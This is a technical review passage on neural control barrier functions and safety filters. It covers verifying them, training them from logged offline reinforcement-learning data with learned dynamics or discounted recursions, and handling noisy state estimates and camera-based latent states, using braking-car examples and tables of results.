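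For the braking car with the slightly cautious barrier h = d − v²/9, full braking gives ḣ = −v + (10/9)v. At speeds from 8 to 10 m/s, the first term is at least −10 and the second is at least 8.9, so bounding them separately shows only that ḣ ≥ −1.1. If we keep both terms as functions of v, they combine to v/9, which is at least 0.89. Separate bounds also prove that ḣ ≥ 0 if we split the speed range into 8 to 8.5, 8.5 to 9, and 9 to 10 m/s and bound the terms on each piece.

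For a network, the verifier bounds each activation function between two straight lines. For example, if the input z of a rectified linear unit (ReLU) lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state that bound h from below and above throughout the region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading general-purpose verifier does this for tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor.

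The derivative condition also needs bounds on the gradient of h, in which activation slopes from different layers multiply each other. The verifier therefore has to bound products of quantities that vary with the state. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀ throughout a region, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right side contains no product of a and b, so linear bounds on each give a linear bound on ab. Vertovec and colleagues apply this rule, known as a McCormick relaxation, from the last layer back to the first, and again when they multiply the gradient by the dynamics. They replace f and g with linear approximations plus a range guaranteed to contain the error.

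A region passes if the lower bound on the condition is non-negative throughout it. If the opposite bounds prove a violation at some state, they refute the barrier. Otherwise the verifier splits the region along its longest edge and checks each part. Splitting may not help where the condition holds with no margin, as on the boundary of the car's best barrier, d − v²/10, because any looseness in the bounds there would leave the result undecided. Training therefore still needs a positive margin, as it does for Lipschitz proofs.

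Vertovec and colleagues verified six tanh networks, each for a different system with two to four state variables, on a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card:

| Neurons in hidden layers | Time | Regions examined | dReal on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
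| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two networks that both methods could verify. But its verification time, which depends at least as much on the system as on the size of the network, ranged from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes for networks with two layers of 64 neurons. Robey and colleagues' aircraft barriers have the same two layers of 64 tanh neurons but six state variables, and would probably require many more regions.

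### Exact checks for ReLU networks

Because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps from one linear piece to the next, a barrier can pass on every piece and still fail where two pieces meet. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose certified set is a diamond. The dynamics are

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

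with no limit on u. On each side of the diamond, some control keeps h from falling. At the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the side on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the side on the left requires u ≥ 5. No control does both, and x₂ increases at a rate of 5 whatever u is, so the system leaves the set. Random sampling would almost certainly miss this, because the corner is a single point.

Zhang and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition. At every boundary state, there must be a piece containing that state and an allowed control that keeps h from falling on that piece without pushing the system out of it. Checking this means examining every combination of pieces that meet at the boundary, and n pieces meeting at one point can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

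For systems with a fixed controller, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that each piece can be checked separately. On a piece where h has the constant gradient w, the certificate requires w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state, including those on edges shared with other pieces. The algorithm finds a first boundary piece by bisecting the line segment between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves from neighbor to neighbor until it has covered the boundary, which must be connected. On each piece, an optimizer searches for a negative value of w·f(x), which would refute the certificate. If the optimizer finds none and the dynamics are nonlinear, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

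Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks, verifying 17 and refuting 7. The earlier method of Zhang and colleagues verified only five of them and could not refute any. The table gives the new method's times for the smallest and largest networks:

| State variables | Smallest network | Time | Largest network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 neurons | 3.9 s | 192 neurons | 13 min |
| 3 | 32 neurons | 5.3 s | 192 neurons | 5.5 h |
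| 4 | 16 neurons | 7.8 s | 48 neurons | 6.3 h |
| 6 | 16 neurons | 5.8 min | 24 neurons | 8.6 h |

With six state variables, checking even 24 neurons takes most of a working day, so this method is far from handling a network the size of the aircraft barriers. Exact checks can also guide training, as in *SEEV* (2024), which uses them to find counterexamples inside the linear pieces and where the pieces meet.

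### Training on whole sets

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove the separate verification step. They pass whole sets of states through the network instead of individual states. The sets are zonotopes, which are images of a cube under a linear map, and they make each layer's output set large enough to contain every possible output.

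The loss has three terms, which penalize the highest value h could take on the unsafe set, the lowest value it could take on the starting set, and the lowest rate of change it could have where h = 0. The set where h = 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the algorithm encloses it again in every round by splitting the state space and discarding parts where h can't be zero. A loss of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere the definition requires, whereas a hinge loss of zero shows only that they hold at the samples.

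The method succeeded from all ten random initializations on each of the 13 test systems, which had two to nine state variables. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On one eight-dimensional system it took 1 second, while FOSSIL, a tool based on counterexamples, took 48 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs.

These results don't show that the method can train large networks in high dimensions. For every system with four or more state variables, the network was a single linear layer, so the boundary of the certified set was flat. The nonlinear networks had layers of only 5 to 10 neurons and were used on systems with at most three state variables. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead used eight hidden neurons for a four-dimensional system, the success rate fell from 100% to between 40% and 90%, depending on the settings. The systems also had no control input left to choose.

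### When the dynamics are unknown

These verifiers all assume that the equations of the dynamics are known. For monotone systems, a simulator can replace the equations. A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The braking car is monotone if we measure its position toward the wall, because starting closer or faster never leaves it farther away or slower. In a monotone system, the next state from the upper corner of a box is an upper limit on the next state from anywhere in the box, so one simulation can cover the whole box.

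In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use this to certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. Under mild assumptions about how they divide the state space, the number of simulations grows only linearly with the number of variables. But the algorithm selects the states and inputs from which each simulation starts, so a fixed log can't replace the simulator.

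With logged data, the usual approach is to fit a dynamics model and verify the barrier against it. Linear bound propagation can handle a neural network model, but the proof applies only to the model. Suppose a model predicts that a car can brake at 5 m/s², and a verifier correctly proves that h = d − v²/9 is valid for that model. If the real brakes manage only 4 m/s², a car moving at 10 m/s needs 12.5 meters to stop, but the barrier certifies it as safe 11.1 meters from the wall.

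This is more likely when the verifier searches for the best allowed control, because it will often select one that nobody in the log tried, such as full braking when every driver braked gently.

### Adding the model error to the derivative condition

A proof carries over to the machine if we know how wrong the model can be. Let f̂ and ĝ be the learned dynamics, and suppose the true rate of change of the state differs from f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u by a vector no longer than ε(x, u). As in Luppi and colleagues' polynomial method, this error can lower ḣ by at most ε(x, u)‖∇h(x)‖, so it is enough to prove that some allowed control satisfies

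∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) − ε(x, u)‖∇h(x)‖ ≥ −α(h(x)).

In linear bound propagation, we can include the error by widening the ranges that already account for the linear approximations of f and g.

For the car with h = d − v²/9, full braking in the model gives ḣ = v/9, or 1.11 at 10 m/s. If the predicted deceleration can be wrong by 0.5 m/s², the general formula subtracts 0.5·√(1 + (20/9)²), or 1.22, and the check fails on the boundary. But the error affects only the speed equation, since the distance always changes at a rate of −v. Bounding each equation's error separately subtracts 0.5·(20/9), or 1.11, and the barrier just passes. Separate bounds therefore help when some of the equations are known exactly from physics.

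Finding a valid ε is harder. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) compute formal error bounds for neural models and treat the error as a bounded disturbance. They get the bounds by linearizing the underlying dynamics, so the method suits a network that replaces known but complicated equations better than one fitted to logged data.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), which certifies stability rather than safety, measures the model's error at grid points. Between grid points, the error can grow by at most the distance to the nearest grid point times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true system. The same formula works for logged states and controls, but a log has gaps. If the two constants add up to 3, a state and control 0.5 away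 from the nearest logged pair add 1.5 to the bound, more than the car's barrier can tolerate. An upper bound on the true system's Lipschitz constant also can't be determined from the log, so it has to come from physical knowledge.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) instead derives an error bound for a learned part of the dynamics from errors in predicted states. The bound holds only with a stated probability, so a barrier proof that relies on it is also probabilistic.

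## Learning a barrier from offline reinforcement learning data without a dynamics model

Offline reinforcement learning trains controllers on fixed logs of transitions (x, u, x′), where x′ is the next state. These logs often include a safety measurement ℓ(x) that is negative exactly on the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They don't contain f and g, which the derivative condition requires. One way to learn a barrier from such data is to fit a model of f and g to the transitions and train the barrier through that model. The other way avoids derivatives by comparing the barrier's values at successive states.

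### Fitting f and g to the log

Tabbara and Sibai predict the next state with

x̂′ = x + (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u)Δt,

where f̂ and ĝ are neural networks and Δt is the time between records. In its simplest form, training minimizes the average of ‖x′ − x̂′‖² over the log. The learned f̂ and ĝ then replace f and g in the derivative term of the hinge loss. Because the log includes failures, Tabbara and Sibai also add a term for transitions that end in an unsafe state, which pushes h to violate the derivative condition there.

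Prediction error alone doesn't show whether the model has separated f from g. Suppose the driver in the log always brakes at 3 m/s². The correct model of the car's acceleration is f̂ = 0 and ĝ = 1, but two wrong models fit the log equally well. One has f̂ = −3 and ĝ = 0, which predicts that braking has no effect. The other has f̂ = 3 and ĝ = 2, which predicts that full braking decelerates the car at 7 m/s² instead of 5. To tell these models apart, the log must contain different controls at similar states. The polynomial methods have a rank condition that detects this problem, but neural networks have no equally simple check.

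Barriers trained through a learned model have had mixed results. Tabbara and Sibai tested a standard neural barrier, without the conservative loss term they propose, on two simulated robots with speed limits. Averaged over five nominal controllers, the filter reduced a normalized measure of violations from 0.74 to 0.39 for a hopping robot but raised it from 1.49 to 2.34 for a swimming one. They suggest that the filter took the swimming robot further from the logged states.

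### Sablas: real next states and a model's gradients

*SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022), an early method, trains a barrier h and a controller together, and reduces the effect of model errors by using the model only for gradients. It estimates the rate of change of h from two successive states, as (h(x′) − h(x))/Δt. If x′ comes from the real machine, this estimate is accurate for short time steps, but it can't be used to improve the controller because we can't tell from it how a different control would have changed x′. Taking x′ from a fitted model lets training differentiate through the model, but the estimate then includes the model's error.

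Sablas combines the two by computing

x̄′ = x̂′ + (x′ − x̂′),

and treating the part in parentheses as a constant during differentiation. The value of x̄′ is then exactly the real next state, while its gradient comes from the model. For example, suppose a car's brakes are 20% weaker than the model predicts. At 10 m/s, the controller requests a deceleration of 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s, but the real speed is 9.6 m/s. Sablas evaluates h at 9.6 m/s, so it correctly judges whether the control was good enough. It overestimates how much harder braking would help, but it still adjusts the controller in the right direction.

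Qin and colleagues tested Sablas in simulation on a drone among 1,024 other drones and on a ship among 32 other ships. The learned controllers eliminated nearly all of the nominal controller's collision time and usually reached their goals. Training took about a million samples, plus 10,000 to 100,000 to fit the model, while the reinforcement learning methods tested for comparison took 10 million. Sablas remained safe with larger model errors than a version that also relied on the model for values.

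However, this form of Sablas can't be trained on a fixed log. The real next state has to result from the current controller's choice of control, so the algorithm runs the machine again in each of its 2,000 training rounds. In a log, the next state results from whatever control was recorded. We could measure the model's error for the recorded controls and assume that it is the same for others, but the log provides no evidence for this assumption. Qin and colleagues also warn that on real hardware, sensor noise can dominate the difference between two successive states.

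Newer methods rely on a dynamics model again but relax other assumptions. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* learns the dynamics, the nominal controller and the barrier from data, without assuming that the dynamics are control-affine. It avoids that assumption by treating the control as part of the state and choosing how fast the control changes. In simulated racing on 200 new layouts, its filter eliminated all 12 unsafe runs without lowering the success rate. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) fits its barrier to the distance from the nearest violation and uses a learned model to plan several steps ahead. Like h = d for the braking car, this barrier doesn't account for stopping distance, so the planner has to look far enough ahead to compensate.

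### A recursion for the barrier's value

The second approach defines the barrier by its values at successive states:

h(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of h(x′)}.

A state's value is the smaller of its own safety measurement and the best value it can reach in one step. Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from h = ℓ, makes h(x) the worst safety measurement the machine will encounter from x under the best possible controls. For the braking car with ℓ = d, this is the distance left after full braking, d − v²/10. The recursion turns the inadequate rule h = d into the best barrier without needing the formula for stopping distance.

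In *V-OCBF*, Tayal and colleagues derive this recursion from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation by replacing the time derivative of h with the difference in h between two successive states. Training therefore requires only x, x′ and ℓ(x), not safety labels or generated negative samples.

Consider a car on a test track where the wall is only a painted line, so that the log continues if the car crosses it. The car brakes at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s and stops one meter past the line. The log records its state once a second:

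| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Start: h = ℓ = d | 21.5 | 9 | 1.5 | −1 |
| After one step | 9 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| After two steps | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After three steps | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each step sets every state's value to the smaller of its own distance and the next state's value from the row above. The last state is its own successor because the car has stopped. After three steps, the violation has reached the first state, where the car was still 21.5 meters from the line. The final values equal d − v²/10 at all four states because the car was already braking as hard as it could.

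### Why the recursion needs discounting

The result depends on starting from h = ℓ. Like the equation that Derajić and colleagues train on, the recursion has useless constant solutions, such as h = −5 for the car's log. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) explains that recursions of this kind need a specific starting point to reach the correct solution. A neural network starts from random weights, so training could lead it to a useless solution.

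Tayal and colleagues use a fix introduced by Jaime Fisac and colleagues in 2019. They train h toward

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), h(x′)},

with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The constant −5 is no longer a solution, because the first term pulls h toward ℓ. If two candidate functions differ by at most some amount, their targets differ by at most γ times that amount, so repeated updates bring all candidates together. As *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, this property guarantees a single solution, to which standard training methods for value functions converge.

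Discounting also introduces an error on the unsafe side. Since ℓ(x) is never smaller than the minimum in the second term, mixing it in can only raise h. The discounted solution is therefore never below the true barrier, and it may certify states from which failure is unavoidable.

The size of the error depends on the time between records. With γ = 0.99 and one record per second, the four states of the car have values of about −0.65, −0.88, −0.98 and −1, so h still excludes all of them. With a record every 0.01 seconds, the same γ gives little weight to anything more than a few seconds ahead, and the value of the first state rises to about +11, even though the car can't stop before the line.

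*V-OCBF*'s main test uses γ = 0.99 and a time step of 0.01 seconds. Its simulated vehicle moves at 0.6 units per second, can turn at up to 1 radian per second, and has to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.2. When heading straight for the center of the obstacle, the vehicle has to start turning at least 0.33 units from the edge. An exact solution of the discounted recursion would wrongly certify head-on states as safe down to about 0.23 units from the edge. A γ closer to 1 would reduce this error but slow convergence.

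Other forms of discounting preserve the boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) presents such a form for the related problem of reaching a target. In a test with the same dynamics as the braking car, its boundary closely matched the undiscounted one, although the values differed.

A simpler version multiplies only the next state's value by γ, giving h(x) = min{ℓ(x), γh(x′)}. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, use this form with the opposite sign. Discounting this way never turns a negative value positive, but it shrinks values toward zero. With a record every 0.01 seconds, the car's first state would have a value of about −0.05, while a state from which the car can stay safe forever would have a value of exactly zero. A small fitting error could therefore reverse a state's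 classification. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out this weakness in another method that preserves the boundary.

Wang and Zhang avoid discounting by learning sets instead of values. They start with all states that are not violations and repeatedly remove any state from which no logged control seems to lead to a state still in the set. On the car's log, this removes state 3 in the first round, state 2 in the second and state 1 in the third. They train a classifier to recognize each new set. Its labels are always 0 or 1, so they don't shrink from round to round.

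They tested the method on a simulated vehicle similar to the one in *V-OCBF* and compared the learned sets with a solution computed on a grid. FVI is the boundary-preserving method they criticize, and FISOR is an offline reinforcement learning method that uses a discounted recursion.

| Method | Unsafe states labeled safe | Safe states labeled unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang's sets | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
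| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI (uses the true dynamics) | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

All of FISOR's errors were overly cautious, whereas discounting alone would cause errors in the opposite direction. Another factor, perhaps how FISOR estimates the best control from the log, must have had a larger effect in this test.

### Expectiles: favoring good controls without trying new ones

The recursion uses the best next state, but the log contains only the next states that the recorded controls produced. Evaluating h for other controls would require a model to predict their next states. Fitting h to the recorded next states would average over all the drivers' actions, including their mistakes.

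Tayal and colleagues use expectile regression, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced to this field to avoid evaluating controls that are missing from the data. Let y be the target minus h(x). Ordinary regression minimizes the average of y², whereas expectile regression minimizes the average of

|τ − 1(y < 0)|·y²,

where 1(y < 0) is 1 if y is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a target above h counts nine times as much as a target equally far below it. This pulls h toward the higher targets, which come from the better controls.

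Suppose the targets at some state are +1 in one transition out of ten and −1 in the other nine. Ordinary regression (τ = 0.5) gives h = −0.8. Raising τ to 0.9 gives h = 0, and raising it to 0.99 gives h = 0.83. As τ approaches 1, h approaches the highest target in the data. Tayal and colleagues keep τ below 1 because a single misleading transition could otherwise determine h.

The effect of τ is easy to calculate for their vehicle, because the log contains steering commands drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Over a step of 0.01 seconds, h changes almost linearly with the steering command, so each τ corresponds to a fixed amount of steering in the better direction:

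| τ | Steering that h assumes, as a share of the limit | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 96.5% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 96.9% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 97.2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 98.3% |

With τ = 0.5, the barrier is what it would be if the vehicle could only drive straight ahead. Even with τ = 0.99, it reflects somewhat weaker steering than the vehicle has. Underestimating the steering makes h more cautious, which offsets some of the error from discounting.

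Safety improves as the barrier assumes stronger steering, which is surprising because the certified set then grows and the filter intervenes later. One possible reason is that more starting states lie outside the smaller sets, where the filter may find no control that meets the constraint. But the differences are small, and some are within the variation between training runs.

No choice of τ can make up for controls missing from the log, but the recursion can combine parts of different runs. If one driver brakes late and reaches a certain state, and another brakes hard from the same state and stops safely, the second run raises the value of that state in the first.

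### Results with a learned model in the filter

For the safety filter, Tayal and colleagues fit f̂ and ĝ to the log in the same way as Tabbara and Sibai, but they don't use this model to train the barrier. They argue that training h through the model would let it evaluate controls that aren't in the log, which the expectile is meant to avoid.

The vehicle data come from 1,500 random starting states. The second test is a boat in a river with two obstacles. The current is up to twice as fast as the boat can move through the water, so the boat often can't hold its position and has to start avoiding the obstacles early. The table gives the percentage of safe episodes, based on 500 episodes for each of five random seeds. COptiDICE is an offline reinforcement learning method that limits the expected total cost of violations.

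| Method | Vehicle | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 68.9 | 87.9 |
| Robey and colleagues' barrier | 92.5 | 88.4 |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.9 | – |
| Tabbara and Sibai's barrier | 93.6 | – |
| FISOR | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| *V-OCBF* | 98.3 | 97.6 |

*V-OCBF* clearly leads in both tests, especially on the boat. All the barrier methods used the same network sizes and learned models, so the differences should come mainly from how h was trained. But random steering is poor training data for two of the other methods. Robey and colleagues' method is designed for data from safe experts, and the in-distribution method relies on some controls being less likely than others, which isn't true of uniformly random steering.

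The vehicle's true dynamics are known, so Tayal and colleagues could measure the effect of the learned model:

| How h was trained | Model in the filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| On logged next states | True dynamics | 99.5% |
| On logged next states | Learned | 98.3% |
| On logged next states | Learned, half the training | 97.0% |
| On logged next states | Learned, a quarter of the training | 96.3% |
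| Through the learned model | Learned | 94.6% |

The failure rate in the last row is about three times as high as in the second row, which supports their decision to keep the model out of training. But this is one comparison on a system with three state variables, so it doesn't show which approach is better in general.

Tayal and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the filter is robust to moderate model errors. The failure rate is low in both but rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, so the learned model seems to account for most of the remaining failures. In another test, adding random noise of up to 20% to the filter's commands hardly affected safety. This is weak evidence of robustness to model errors, because random noise largely averages out over many short steps, while a model that overestimates the brakes is wrong in the same direction every time.

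*V-OCBF* also had the fewest violations, close to zero, on five simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. These robots have to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and their logs contain between 249,000 and 2.1 million transitions. The other neural barriers did much worse on these robots than on the vehicle.

It is unclear which value of τ Tayal and colleagues used in the main vehicle test. They write that they selected τ = 0.9 for their main experiments, but the 98.3% they report is identical to their result for τ = 0.99. With τ = 0.9 the figure would be 97.7%, still better than the other methods.

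### Does the learned barrier keep the system safe?

Tayal and colleagues say that their recursion guarantees forward invariance over one step if the barrier and its derivatives are exact. This holds for the undiscounted recursion because h(x) can't exceed the best next value, so some control leads to a state where h is at least as high. If h starts non-negative, it can therefore stay non-negative forever. Their published proof covers only the link between the recursion and the continuous-time condition, up to the error from using finite time steps.

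The argument doesn't apply to the discounted recursion, which is the one they train on. Consider a state where h = 0 and ℓ is positive. The discounted recursion then gives

best next value = −(1 − γ)ℓ/γ,

which is negative. Even with the best control, the machine leaves the certified set in the next step. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, for example, the best next value is about −0.01. So even a perfectly trained network doesn't describe a control-invariant set if the boundary contains such states. The problem disappears only as γ approaches 1.

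The filter also uses the gradient of h, but training compares only values. Suppose h is too high by 0.001 at one state and too low by 0.001 at another state 0.01 away. These errors barely affect the loss, but they change the slope between the two states by 0.2, which is substantial given that a distance measurement has a slope of 1. The hinge loss at least penalizes violations of the derivative condition at the samples.

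A third weakness is that the filter may select controls that do not appear in the log, even though training avoids them. The example of the car whose log fits three different models shows how wrong the learned model can be about such controls.

Tayal and colleagues also allow the filter to violate its constraint at a penalty, so that it always returns a command. They report that violations stayed close to zero in their experiments. They acknowledge that the learned barrier isn't a verified certificate and has only empirical guarantees.

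### When a high expectile rewards luck

Expectile regression assumes that next states differ because the controls differ, but if the dynamics are random, the same control can lead to different next states. Suppose every driver brakes in the same way on an icy road, and one in ten happens to find grip and stop in time. With targets of +1 for that driver and −1 for the others, τ = 0.99 gives h = 0.83, the same value as if one driver in ten had chosen a better control. Because h is positive, the barrier certifies the state as safe, even though nine out of ten cars crash from it.

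The loss can't distinguish the two cases because h depends only on the state. Tayal and colleagues recognize the danger and recommend a very high τ only when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. Their results on three of the Safety Gymnasium robots fit this explanation. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost, which measures violations:

| Robot | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
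|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 565 / 0 | 792 / 0 | 735 / 0.02 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 / 0 | 680 / 0 | 583 / 0.05 |
| Hopper | 97 / 0 | 770 / 0 | 527 / 0.27 |

Raising the expectile from 0.5 to 0.9 greatly increased the reward without causing any violations, but raising it further made both reward and safety worse. A high expectile can also hurt ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that it lowered Implicit Q-Learning's total return by 16.2%.

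Implicit Q-Learning addresses this problem by training a second function, Q(x, u), which *V-OCBF* leaves out. Q is trained by ordinary regression, so it averages over the possible outcomes of each control. The expectile then applies only to differences between controls. On the icy road, Q would be −0.8 for the one way of braking in the log, and h would also be −0.8 for any τ. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* uses two functions in this way.

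Averaging over outcomes avoids overvaluing a control because of a lucky transition, but a control with a positive average can still be unsafe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the discounted recursion that averages h over random next states. If a control leads to a value of +1 with 90% probability and −5 with 10% probability, the average is +0.4, so the state counts as safe despite a 10% chance of failure.

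Wang and Zhang's sets have a similar problem. Their method keeps a state if it estimates at least a 10% probability that a logged transition stays in the set, so it can keep states where staying in the set depends on luck. They prove that the method finds the states the log shows to be safe, but the proof requires deterministic transitions and accurate estimates of these probabilities.

### Removing the model from the filter

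A function of both state and control can also replace the model at run time. The machine can check a proposed command by evaluating Q(x, u), without f, g or the gradient of h. Wang and Zhang train two networks to predict the probability that a control leads to a state in the learned set. Their controller applies the nominal command if both predictions are at least 99%. Otherwise it compares ten similar commands and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

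In tests on 17 benchmark tasks in robot control and simulated driving, this controller stayed within the cost limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods compared. Still, the replacement command doesn't have to pass the 99% check, so the machine may carry out a command that both networks classify as unsafe.

*Safe Flow Q-Learning*, which shares three authors with *V-OCBF*, abandons the model-based filter for this reason. According to the paper, learned dynamics can introduce noise that is fatal in safety-critical cases. The method trains its own policy rather than correcting another controller. This policy maximizes reward only where Q predicts safety and otherwise moves toward safer controls. The method uses conformal prediction to adjust the safety threshold. The policy had no violations in the boat task.

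Without a model, however, the predictions depend even more on which controls the log contains. A control-affine model can learn the effect of the brakes from gentle braking at various strengths and extend it to full braking, because the control enters linearly. Q has no such structure, so its prediction for full braking may be arbitrary if the log contains no braking that hard.

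## Noisy state estimates, camera images and learned latent states

Most of the filters described so far evaluate h at the machine's exact state, but a real machine has only sensor readings. If an estimator recovers the state with bounded error, a stricter derivative condition can allow for that error. If nobody has defined a state, a network can compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and the barrier becomes a function of the latent state.

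### Bounded errors in the state estimate

The robust output barrier of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that each measurement determines the state. One camera image may be enough for a position, while a speed takes a sequence of images. An estimator turns the measurement into an estimate x̂ that lies within a distance Δ_x of the true state. The dynamics model f̂, ĝ has error bounds Δ_f and Δ_g. For every measurement the machine can receive in the certified set, some allowed control must satisfy

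∇h(x̂)·(f̂(x̂) + ĝ(x̂)u) + α(h(x̂)) − ‖∇h(x̂)‖(Δ_f + Δ_g‖u‖) − L_B Δ_x ≥ 0.

The term with Δ_f and Δ_g allows for model error, as it does in formal verification. The last term allows for estimation error, and L_B is a Lipschitz constant for everything to the left of that term, with u held fixed. So if the inequality holds at the estimate, the ordinary derivative condition holds at the true state. This is the same margin argument as before, with the estimate in place of the sample. Both corrections can grow with the size of u, so the safety filter may no longer be a quadratic program, but it is still convex.

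Suppose the braking car's distance sensor can be wrong by 1 meter, while its speed and brakes are known exactly. With h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = h, the correction for this error is 1. At 10 m/s and a reading of 20 meters, the filter requires u ≤ −0.5 instead of u ≤ 0. At the same speed, no command satisfies the condition if the reading is below 11 meters, although the car may still have room to stop.

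To solve this problem, the brakes must be able to raise h on the boundary. Subtracting a constant from h doesn't achieve this, because full braking on the new boundary still only holds h steady. With h = d − v²/8, full braking at 10 m/s raises h by 2.5 per second, which is enough, but the certified set at that speed then starts at 12.5 meters instead of 10. This barrier also fails below 8 m/s, because braking has little effect on h when the car is slow. If the error bounds are too large, the training problem may have no solution.

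The estimation error also changes how dense the data must be. When the state is known, the derivative condition extends from the samples to the states between them if ε ≤ m_dyn/L_q. With estimates, every true state in the demonstrated region lies within ε of some recorded estimate, and that estimate lies within Δ_x of the state that produced it. The two true states are therefore at most ε + Δ_x apart. If L_Y bounds how fast the measurement changes with the state, the requirement becomes

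L_Y(ε + Δ_x) ≤ m_dyn/L_q,

where L_q now refers to changes in the measurement. Even with infinitely many demonstrations, the left side is still L_Y Δ_x. More data can't make up for a poor estimator. The conditions on the safe and negative samples don't change, because they concern only the values of h.

### Lane keeping with a dashboard camera

In the CARLA driving simulator, the barrier controlled only the steering, and a built-in controller set the speed. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the planned path, and the heading error. Lindemann and colleagues fitted the speed dynamics to data, used a standard bicycle model for the steering, and estimated error bounds of 0.1 from simulations. The expert was an automatic controller with access to the exact state, and the training data came from a left turn on one course.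 There was no nominal controller, so the filter chose the smallest steering command that met the barrier condition, and the barrier alone had to keep the car in its lane.

In the camera version, an 18-layer network estimated the sideways distance from images, while the other three quantities remained exact. Lindemann and colleagues set the error bound Δ_x to 0.5, based on the network's errors on its training data when the car was within 2 meters of the path. The errors were larger farther from the path, but no barrier was feasible with a larger bound.

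The experiments compared the car's largest sideways deviation with the expert's from many starting positions, on the training course and on a new one. The gap was wider with images than with the exact state, which is unsurprising because the expert always had the exact state. The robust barrier still did better than one trained with all the error bounds set to zero.

The experiment has no safety proof because Lindemann and colleagues tuned the settings for good driving instead of meeting every condition of their theorem. With m_dyn = 0.01 and Δ_x = 0.5, the density condition requires L_q L_Y ≤ 0.02 even with unlimited data, which would make the derivative condition almost insensitive to the car's position. They also chose L_B at run time to get the best driving results, without proving that it was an upper bound. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that finite data can be used to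 bound the estimation error with high probability.

### Barriers on latent states

Castañeda and colleagues don't need a predefined state. They train three networks on logged images and controls:

- An encoder combines the current image with the previous latent state and control to produce the new latent state.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state.
- A dynamics model predicts how the latent state changes under a given control.

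Training penalizes errors in the reconstructed images and in predictions several steps ahead. The dynamics model is control-affine by construction, so the filter is still a quadratic program. Encoding an image and solving the program together take less than 5 milliseconds. The barrier is trained the same way as for physical states, with unlikely controls supplying the negative samples.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks with 64-by-64-pixel images. In the first, a camera looks down on a robot that has to cross a 10-meter room with a square obstacle in the middle. The log contains 5,000 two-second runs with random controls, and the latent state has three dimensions. In the second, a car with a forward-facing camera drives through a corridor with four right-angle turns. The log contains 450 five-second segments of human driving. The nominal controller drives straight ahead at 3.5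 m/s, so the filter has to make every turn.

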